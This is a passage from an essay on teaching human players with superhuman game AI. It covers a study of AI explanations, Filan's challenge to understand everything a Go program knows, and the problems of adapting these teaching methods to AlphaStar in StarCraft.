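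The person's own answer worked no better as a foil than the predicted one. People who had to answer first also felt less competent and less free in their choices, perhaps because the AI kept criticising them. A review in which players say what they would do before they see the agent's move could have the same effect. An imitation model could avoid this by predicting the players' moves instead. However, how competent people felt was not correlated with how much they learned.

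The contrast did not help people reject the AI's bad suggestions. They followed about 58% of them, whether they saw a contrast with a predicted answer or only the AI's reasons. On those questions, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. The experiment made this hard to avoid, since the alternative in these cases was even worse than the AI's suggestion. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from strange decisions, because some of them will be mistakes.

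The final questions came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted. The participants were online workers who initially chose the best exercise only about 30% of the time, and the explanations gave them simple facts to remember, such as that pilates improves flexibility. A StarCraft professional already knows the facts of the game, so she is more likely to disagree with an agent about how much a threat matters or what will happen in two minutes. A one-sentence explanation may do less to change her mind about those judgments.

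### Everything the best Go program knows

The grandmasters studied a handful of AlphaZero's concepts. Daniel Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, proposed the more ambitious goal of knowing everything the best Go program knows about Go. He chose Go because understanding a program that plans would be useful practice for understanding more capable AI systems. Someone who succeeded should be able to describe, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copies its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the original's numbers.

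Many of the replies questioned what "knowing" could mean here. A commenter, interstice, suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. The weights would be the ones that best predict winning, and there might be no shorter way to describe them. Chess endgame tables are a more extreme case. They list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. A programmer can fully understand how to build such a table without knowing the result it lists for a particular position.

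Even with a simple program, it can be unclear what full understanding requires. In another reply, a commenter considered a routine that calculates square roots by repeated approximation. It isn't obvious whether someone who fully understands the routine has to know the proof that it works, how it rounds the last digit, or just that five repetitions are usually enough. The same commenter pointed out that two Go programs trained from different random starting points may be equally strong and still choose different moves, which nobody could work out from the principles of Go.

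A commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed measuring knowledge by how well someone predicts the program's moves. That would give a clear score, but a second copy of the program would score perfectly even if no one understood its decisions, so the rules would have to forbid using one. Filan replied that he had been thinking of knowledge as beliefs a person could state. Another participant compared this to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements. Filan accepted that success would take a massive effort.

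Nisan, another commenter, offered two easier versions. In one, a system uses what the program has learned to answer any question about a game, move or principle, so nobody has to hold all the knowledge at once. A person would still have to know what to ask. In the other, researchers condense what the program has learned into a one-year course for professionals. Jacob Pfau added that an efficient explanation has to build on what each learner already knows, which is also the idea behind Buçinca and colleagues' predicted answers.

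The course seems the best goal for explaining how an agent differs from people. It can leave out everything professionals already know, along with the 20,000 weights that no one could use, and an examiner can test whether graduates play better. It would not meet Filan's original standard, because a player could finish the course and still be surprised by the program's next move, but players don't need to predict every move to improve.

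### What StarCraft makes harder

A grandmaster can start thinking about a chess position immediately, but a StarCraft exercise would have to include everything the player had seen up to the decision. If each exercise began with five minutes of play from one player's view, twelve exercises would include an hour of watching. AlphaStar also isn't far enough ahead of the best players to mark the answers reliably.

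The method for finding new concepts would also need to change. AlphaZero considers several lines of play before it moves, so researchers can compare the line it chose with those it rejected. AlphaStar chooses its actions without searching ahead, so researchers would have to create the alternatives by rewinding the game and making the agent do something else. By the time a strategic choice showed its effects, the two versions of the game would differ in hundreds of small ways, and a direction in the network's activations that separates them might reflect only which side happened to win a fight.

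Shin and colleagues' way of measuring novelty would not work in StarCraft, because almost every game becomes unique within seconds. A cruder record, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings, would work better, though it would miss anything new about how a player used them.

Examples can mislead players when the game hides information. If an agent builds no air defences in ten examples because its scouts found no aircraft, players who see only the moment of the decision may learn to skip air defences in general. The examples should include what the scouts found and a few situations in which the agent built air defences.

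Unit control may be the hardest problem. The chess method keeps a concept if a weaker version of AlphaZero can learn it. A weaker version of AlphaStar would be a bad stand-in for a human student, because it might still steer three groups of Stalkers at once. It could learn the plan that beat MaNa's Immortals, and people would then be taught a plan they can't carry out. The student model should instead play with human limits on speed, precision and attention. A model trained to imitate players at the learner's level might be a good starting point, as Maia could be for chess. With that student, a plan that depends on superhuman control should fail the test, while building extra workers might pass.

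None of the teaching studies described here used StarCraft. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) covers StarCraft II, but it examines how players react to learning that their opponent is superhuman. Expert players who had been experimenting with new strategies concluded that the AI was unbeatable and turned to lesser goals, such as surviving longer. Much of this evidence comes from simulated players, so it is only suggestive. If real players react the same way, a teacher might do better to present an agent's strange plan as something to try than as the choice of a superior player.

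A first experiment could teach one group of players to build extra workers, as AlphaStar does, and explain that these replace workers lost in raids. A second group would get the same amount of ordinary coaching. Both groups should then play against the same fixed set of opponents. Win rates on the public server would be misleading because its matchmaking system gives players stronger opponents as they improve. If the lesson raised a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
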